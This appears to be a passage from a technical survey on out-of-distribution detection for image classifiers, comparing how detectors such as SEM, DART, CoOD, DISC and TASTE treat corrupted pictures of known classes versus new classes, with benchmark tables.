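NegLabel's AUROC was slightly higher on sketches than on ordinary photographs, whereas every detector in the ImageNet-OOD tests fell below chance on sketches. The two studies used different new classes, since ImageNet-OOD was only one of the six sets in the NegLabel tests, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. CLIP learned from captioned pictures on the web, which include many drawings, so a sketch of a dog is probably not very different from what it was trained on.

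Even with this model, ClusterMine had to accept 49% of the new-class pictures to accept 95% of the corrupted ones, almost twice the share it had to accept with ordinary photographs. A threshold chosen on clear pictures would accept fewer new-class pictures, but it would reject more than 5% of the corrupted ones.

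## Attempts to separate the two shifts, and whether corrupted inputs should be rejected

A new-class detector should accept a corrupted picture of a known class even if the classifier mislabels it, but a failure detector should reject it. Some researchers take a third position, that a detector should flag any input that has become unsafe to classify automatically, even if the label is right.

### The case for rejecting only new classes

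A detector that rejects every input whose appearance has changed wastes the classifier's robustness to such changes. In one benchmark from *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a network learns to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from a single Spanish image bank, and the test includes X-rays from other sources, among them a German medical school. A detector that rejected X-rays just because they came from another machine would make the system useless at other hospitals.

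The paper's best evidence comes from handwritten digits. A score based only on simple statistics of the network's first layer, which describe a picture's style rather than its content, separated the MNIST digits from six other datasets with an AUROC of at least 99.8%, better than MSP or ODIN. A detector can therefore do almost perfectly on this kind of test without recognising any digits.

MSP and ODIN did much worse when they also had to accept house numbers and digits from postal mail, which show the same ten classes in another style. MSP's AUROC against a set of letters fell from 88.8% to 32.5%, and ODIN's from 89.9% to 29.0%. The test was severe, because more than three quarters of its familiar images were house numbers or postal digits.

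This rule is safe only if the classifier generalises as well as its designers hoped. For example, the detector should accept house numbers under this rule even though a network trained on handwritten digits may misread many of them.

### The case for rejecting the classifier's mistakes

Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), argue that the detector should accept a blurred picture of a dog only if the deployed classifier still labels it correctly. By this standard, full-spectrum detection, which accepts all covariate-shifted pictures, is correct for a classifier that labels every one of them correctly. Hsu and colleagues' rule in the Generalised ODIN paper, which rejects all such pictures, is correct for a classifier that gets every ordinary picture right and every shifted one wrong. Real classifiers fall between these cases, labelling some shifted pictures correctly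 and others wrongly.

The rule also changes how one sets the threshold. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 ordinary pictures correctly. The usual threshold rejects the 50 lowest-scoring pictures, and if 40 of those are mislabelled, the detector rejects only 10 correctly labelled ones. Averly and Chao require the detector to accept 95% of the *correctly labelled* pictures, so it can reject 40 of them. The threshold can therefore be higher, and the detector rejects more foxes.

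They tested several detectors on ImageNet classifiers and found that no detector was consistently best at finding new classes, mislabelled shifted pictures and mislabelled ordinary ones. MSP often beat newer methods on the mislabelled pictures, in line with the failure-detection results on ImageNet-OOD. They found that the more shifted pictures a classifier labels correctly, the easier its remaining mistakes on such pictures are to detect. A more robust classifier would then make fewer mistakes, and those mistakes would be easier to detect.

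If pictures of dogs and cats are blurred beyond recognition and the two animals are equally common, a classifier that guesses will label half of them correctly. Under the rule, a detector should accept only that half, although nothing in the pictures distinguishes it from the other half. A perfect score is therefore sometimes impossible, and the best a detector can do is estimate how likely the label is to be right.

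### The case for flagging unsafe inputs

In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) argue that raising a warning may be easier than giving a correct answer. They also describe inputs for which better generalisation does not help. A photograph of a dog next to a cat shows two known classes, so a detector of new classes should accept it, but neither label is adequate. In a more serious example, a system screening for dangerous objects is given a picture of a knife and a hat, labels it "hat" and passes it as safe.

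Guille-Escuret and colleagues' benchmark, BROAD, uses ImageNet-1K as the familiar data and tests five kinds of shift: new classes, corruptions, pictures with several known objects, computer-generated images and adversarial attacks. The corruptions are blur, noise, snow and brightness, all at the highest severity. ODIN runs with $T = 1000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0014$. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-50 on four of the five shifts. The ensemble is their own method.

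| Detector | New classes | Corruptions | Several known objects | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.3 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 55.6 |
| ODIN | 73.6 | 88.5 | 64.5 | 61.5 |
| ViM | 81.6 | 87.0 | 49.0 | 53.3 |
| SHE | 76.7 | 89.8 | 60.9 | 63.9 |
| Ensemble | 80.4 | 90.6 | 60.8 | 62.4 |

If all of these shifts deserve a warning, ViM is a poor choice, because it does well on new classes but no better than chance on pictures with several known objects. All five detectors were better at detecting corruptions than new classes. With a vision transformer, however, most were better at detecting new classes. ODIN, for example, scored 91.7% on new classes and 79.7% on corruptions.

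The ensemble fits a Gaussian mixture to the scores that eight detectors give to correctly labelled familiar images, so it can also flag an unusual combination of scores. On the transformer, it raised the average AUROC over all five shifts to 84.4%, from 77.6% for the best single detector. On the ResNet-50, it improved on the best single detector, SHE, by only 1.9 points.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues observe that detectors rank similarly whether the goal is to find all corrupted images or only the misclassified ones, and suggest that there may be no need to trade one goal off against the other. But their test for the second goal compares misclassified corrupted images with correctly classified clean ones. It leaves out corrupted images that the model classifies correctly, which are the ones on which the two goals conflict.

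In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using only photographs without ink marks or colour charts. Accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 on those with black ink. The patient records don't identify the photographs that contain ink, so only a detector that analyses the image can find them.

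Existing detectors find some colours of ink much more easily than others. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which is similar in colour to skin lesions, than for black ink. The nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC was about 86% for red ink and 70% for green, purple and black ink together. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

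Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts in the photographs to check that colour was responsible. Most of the 40 detectors still did worse when a chart's colour differed from the lesion's. In chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. After the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the network, dark squares became easier to detect than bright ones.

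One likely reason is that ink colour mostly changes the features in directions where familiar images already vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis distance gives such directions little weight. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions, identified from colour charts, narrowed the gap on ink for several detectors.

The harm an ink colour did to the classifier correlated only weakly with how well the Mahalanobis detector found it (0.39, over a handful of colours), so a detector of this kind can't be relied on to flag the most harmful marks. A fall of 9 points probably still leaves most labels correct, so flagging every photograph with black ink would send many correct diagnoses for review. The extra review may be worthwhile in a clinic but not in an application that sorts holiday photographs.

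The table shows what each rule requires for pictures of known animals.

| Picture | Classifier's label | Reject only new classes | Reject mistakes | Flag unsafe inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly blurred dog | dog | accept | accept | flag |
| Badly blurred dog | cat | accept | reject | flag |
| Dog next to a cat | dog | accept | unclear | flag |

Part of the dispute is about what the system does after a rejection. Rejecting a blurred photograph of a dog is reasonable if the system then asks for a sharper one, but wrong if it tells the user "this is none of the known animals". A system with only one rejection signal can't determine which response to give, which is a practical reason to separate the two shifts.

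### Subtracting the style

SEM, the detector proposed in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tries to remove the effect of appearance from the score. It assumes that the features $x$ of an image combine a content part $x_s$ and a style part $x_n$ that vary independently, so that $p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$. Then

$$s_{\text{SEM}}(x) = \log p(x_s) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n).$$

SEM estimates $p(x)$ from the network's last features, which reflect both content and style. For $p(x_n)$, it uses the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first convolutional layer, taken over the whole image. These numbers describe properties such as contrast and colour but not where anything is. SEM reduces each set of features to at most 50 dimensions and fits a mixture of Gaussians to it, with one Gaussian per class for the last features and three for the style features.

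It also retrains the network for ten epochs, using blended pictures as examples of unusual style, which makes the style statistics of familiar images more compact. Apart from these blended pictures, the method uses only the training data.

Invented numbers show how the subtraction is meant to work.

| Picture | $\log p(x)$ | $\log p(x_n)$ | SEM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | −10 | −4 | −6 |
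| Blurred dog | −18 | −12 | −6 |
| Clear fox | −16 | −4 | −12 |

The blurred dog ranks as less familiar than the fox on $\log p(x)$ alone. Subtracting the style term corrects the order, but only because blur lowered both terms by 8. The two terms come from different layers, and blur need not lower them by the same amount. If blur also hid the dog's markings and lowered $\log p(x)$ to −26, the dog would score −14 and rank below the fox again.

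The paper tested SEM with CIFAR-10 as the training set. Corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes counted as familiar. With CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as the unfamiliar inputs, SEM's average AUROC was 75.7%, compared with 72.5% for the Mahalanobis detector, 71.6% for MSP and 61.2% for ODIN. Its FPR95 was 87%, slightly worse than the energy score's 83%.

The lead was far larger on digits, where SEM reached 88.5% on near-OOD data and MSP reached 36.1%. However, the density of the last features alone gave 87.3%, so subtracting the style added only about one point. On far-OOD data, subtracting it added about nine points, from 60.8% to 69.7%.

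The subtraction can also make detection worse, because an unfamiliar style raises the SEM score whatever the picture shows. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, SEM had an FPR95 of 99.7% on handwritten digits. In the test without shifted familiar images, its AUROC for separating textures from MNIST digits was 77.3%, compared with 99.3% for MSP.

### Learning the difference from the test images

SEM needs a definition of style in advance. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DART, which instead learns from the unlabelled images it receives during use. DART relies on the observation that equally corrupted familiar and unfamiliar images still form separate groups in feature space, although both groups have moved.

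For the first batch of images, DART computes MSP and chooses the threshold that divides the scores into the two most distinct groups. It averages the features of each group to get two *prototypes*, one for familiar images and one for unfamiliar ones. The line between the prototypes is the direction along which the groups differ. For each later image, DART measures the distance $d_{\text{ID}}$ to the familiar prototype and $d_{\text{OOD}}$ to the unfamiliar one, and computes

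$$s_{\text{DART}}(x) = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{ID}}}{d_{\text{ID}} + d_{\text{OOD}}}.$$

An image at a distance of 2 from the familiar prototype and 6 from the unfamiliar one scores 0.75. After each batch, DART divides the images into two groups by this score, discards outliers and moves each prototype partway towards its group's new average. It does this at several layers and averages the scores, because blur affects the early layers most and noise the late ones. At regular intervals it compares the prototypes with the images that MSP rates as familiar, and swaps the two prototypes if they seem to have changed places.

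Lee and colleagues applied 15 corruptions at the highest severity to both the ImageNet and the OOD pictures. Each batch was half familiar and half unfamiliar.

| Detector | AUROC, corrupted | FPR95, corrupted | AUROC, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.8 | 71.6 | 86.9 |
| ODIN | 80.0 | 59.3 | 81.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 37.8 | 95.6 | 75.9 |
| ViM | 30.3 | 97.3 | 87.6 |
| DART | 89.1 | 19.2 | 96.1 |

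ViM and nearest neighbours, which rely on statistics of the clean training images, fell well below chance when both groups were corrupted. DART was best on all five OOD sets, though it reached only 66.6% on ImageNet-O, the hardest. On corrupted CIFAR-100, OODD, which also learns from test images, had an AUROC of 83.6%, compared with 77.7% for DART.

These tests compare corrupted familiar images with corrupted unfamiliar ones, so they don't show whether DART would rate a blurred dog as more familiar than a clear fox. A smaller experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closer. It mixed clean and noisy pictures in the same batches, and DART had an AUROC of 93.9%. If half the familiar pictures and half the unfamiliar ones were noisy, a quarter of all pairs matched a noisy familiar picture with a clean unfamiliar one. Even if all of DART's errors were among those pairs, it ranked about 76% of them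 correctly. That is a good result, because most detectors do badly on this comparison, but the experiment used only one kind of noise.

DART needs the unfamiliar images to resemble each other. When Lee and colleagues mixed all five OOD sets, its AUROC fell to 68.1%. They report that it still works when only 1% of the images are unfamiliar, provided it has found the right direction early on. But DART always divides a batch into two groups, so in a batch of clear and blurred dogs with no foxes, it might separate the clear images from the blurred ones.

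### Looking at the parts of an object

A dog in a blurred photo or a drawing still has a head, legs and a tail in the usual places. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents CoOD, a method that compares these parts instead of the whole picture. CoOD needs no training of its own, but it uses CLIP, part names from a language model and 1% of the training images.

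The language model lists a few visible parts for each class, such as "head", "limb-paw", "tail" and "trunk" for a cat. CoOD finds the region of the image that corresponds to each part, blurs everything else and passes the result through CLIP. For each class it multiplies the probability of the class by the average probability of its parts,

$$s_{\text{parts}}(x) = \max_y\; p(y \mid x)\,\frac{1}{|P_y|}\sum_{j \in P_y} p(j \mid x_{yj}),$$

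where $P_y$ is the list of parts for class $y$ and $x_{yj}$ is the image with only part $j$ left sharp.

A second score measures how well the arrangement of the parts matches the training images. CoOD matches small patches of each part to patches in the stored training images, then looks for a shift, rotation or stretch that aligns them. If a cup has its handle on the inside, the patches match but their positions don't. The final score is the part score plus $\alpha$ times the arrangement score, where $\alpha$ is a weight.

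In one test, Liu and colleagues measured how well detectors could separate covariate-shifted pictures of 314 familiar ImageNet classes from ordinary photographs of the other 686, which were treated as unfamiliar. CoOD had an AUROC of 79.6%, or 80.1% when it also used names of likely unknown classes. ODIN had an AUROC of 58.0%.

ODIN is a weak baseline here. The best competitor, a version of MCM that also uses local patches, scored 69.0%. A fast version of CoOD that uses the same part names without locating the parts scored 68.3%, so the gain seems to come from locating the parts and checking their arrangement. Even the full method had an FPR95 of 58%.

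The shifted pictures in this test were renditions, sketches, newly collected photographs and photographs that classifiers often mislabel. None had artificial blur or noise. CoOD assumes that the parts remain visible, which is reasonable for a sketch but less so for a badly blurred dog. When no validation set is available, Liu and colleagues choose $\alpha$ using "unfamiliar" images that they make by rotating and blurring familiar ones. This could make CoOD more likely to reject blurred dogs.

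CoOD's advantage also depends on the kind of shift. On a 104-class test with unusual viewpoints and cluttered backgrounds, ODIN reached 95.1% and CoOD 93.6%. CoOD is slow, processing about 1.5 images per second on hardware where MCM processes 89.

### Naming the kind of shift

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) presents DISC, a method for identifying what kind of shift has occurred. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from familiar images. DISC adds noise to a new image at several levels and uses the model to remove it. It then compares the noisy and restored versions using measures that include pixel error, local structure, texture, spatial frequency and similarity in a separate vision network. These measures give many numbers for each image, from which a small classifier can learn to identify the shift.

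Jaziri and colleagues also prove that a detector using a single score cannot always distinguish between different shifts. If many different images receive the same score, some of them can become more common and others rarer without changing the distribution of scores.

The proof shows that such shifts exist for any score of this kind, but it does not show that blur and new classes are among them. It also applies to a list of numbers, as long as different images can still produce the same list. Experiments are needed to determine whether several measures separate the shifts that matter.

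For ImageNet, the test was to identify which of five collections an unfamiliar image came from: corrupted images (ImageNet-C), hard photographs of known classes (ImageNet-A), new classes (ImageNet-O), CIFAR-10 or handwritten digits.

| Input to the small classifier | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN score | 21.8% | 43.4% |
| Ten standard scores together | 33.7% | 70.8% |
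| DISC | 62.0% | 71.3% |

On ImageNet, DISC clearly adds information that the standard scores lack. On CIFAR-10, ten ordinary scores together did about as well as DISC, which suggests that part of the difficulty comes from using only one score at a time. The average accuracy doesn't measure how often DISC confuses corrupted pictures with new classes, because digits and CIFAR-10 pictures are probably much easier to recognise.

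The small classifier needs labelled examples of each kind of shift, so it can't identify a type of corruption that wasn't in its training data. Without labels, grouping the ImageNet images by similarity recovered the right collection 47.8% of the time. DISC also has to run the diffusion model at many noise levels for every image.

### Asking whether the shift affects the output

If the aim is to reject mistakes, the kind of shift matters less than its effect on the classifier. TASTE, from Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, combines the direction in which an image departs from the training data with the direction in which the classifier's output is sensitive. For an output $f$, such as the probability of the predicted class, and a training density $p$, it computes

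$$r(x) = \Delta f(x) + \nabla \log p(x)^\top \nabla f(x),$$

where $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $f$ with respect to each pixel value. A diffusion model supplies an estimate of $\nabla \log p$, which points towards more typical images. Under mild conditions, $r$ averages zero over the training distribution. Over a test distribution $q$ its average is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r(x)] = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\nabla f(x)^\top\, \nabla \log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\Big],$$

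so a shift at right angles to the classifier's sensitivity contributes nothing. In practice, TASTE subtracts the average on held-out training data to correct for errors in the diffusion model.

For example, suppose the training data follow a normal distribution centred at $(0,0)$ with variance 1 in every direction, and the output is $f(x) = x_2 - x_1$. Then $r(x) = x_1 - x_2$. Moving all the data by 10 units along the diagonal $(1,1)$ leaves both the output and the average of $r$ unchanged. Moving it by 10 units along $(1,-1)$ raises the average of $r$ to about 14.1. Both shifts move the data to points where the training density is equally low.

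Kozyra and Reinert saw similar behaviour with handwritten digits. Shifting a digit sideways affected neither the network's accuracy nor the TASTE score, but rotating it lowered accuracy and raised the score. If blurring an image of a dog changes only what the classifier ignores, the TASTE score should not rise.

But sensitivity does not imply error. In the small example, the second move would raise the score even if $f$ were correct everywhere. TASTE is also unsuited to new-class detection, because a fox may differ from dogs only in ways that the classifier ignores.

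TASTE's benchmark results are modest. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC averaged over adversarial attacks, corruptions and new classes was 63.0%, compared with 60.8% for ViM and 57.8% for ODIN. On corrupted images alone it scored 61.9%, slightly below the energy score's 62.6%. On the standard OOD sets it scored 76.5%, compared with 85.2% for the energy score. It also took about 20 times as long per image as MSP on ImageNet.

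The corruption test counts every corrupted picture as one to detect, so it doesn't measure what TASTE is for. A score that ignores harmless corruptions should do badly on it. A fairer test would count accepting a corrupted picture as a success if the classifier still labels it correctly.
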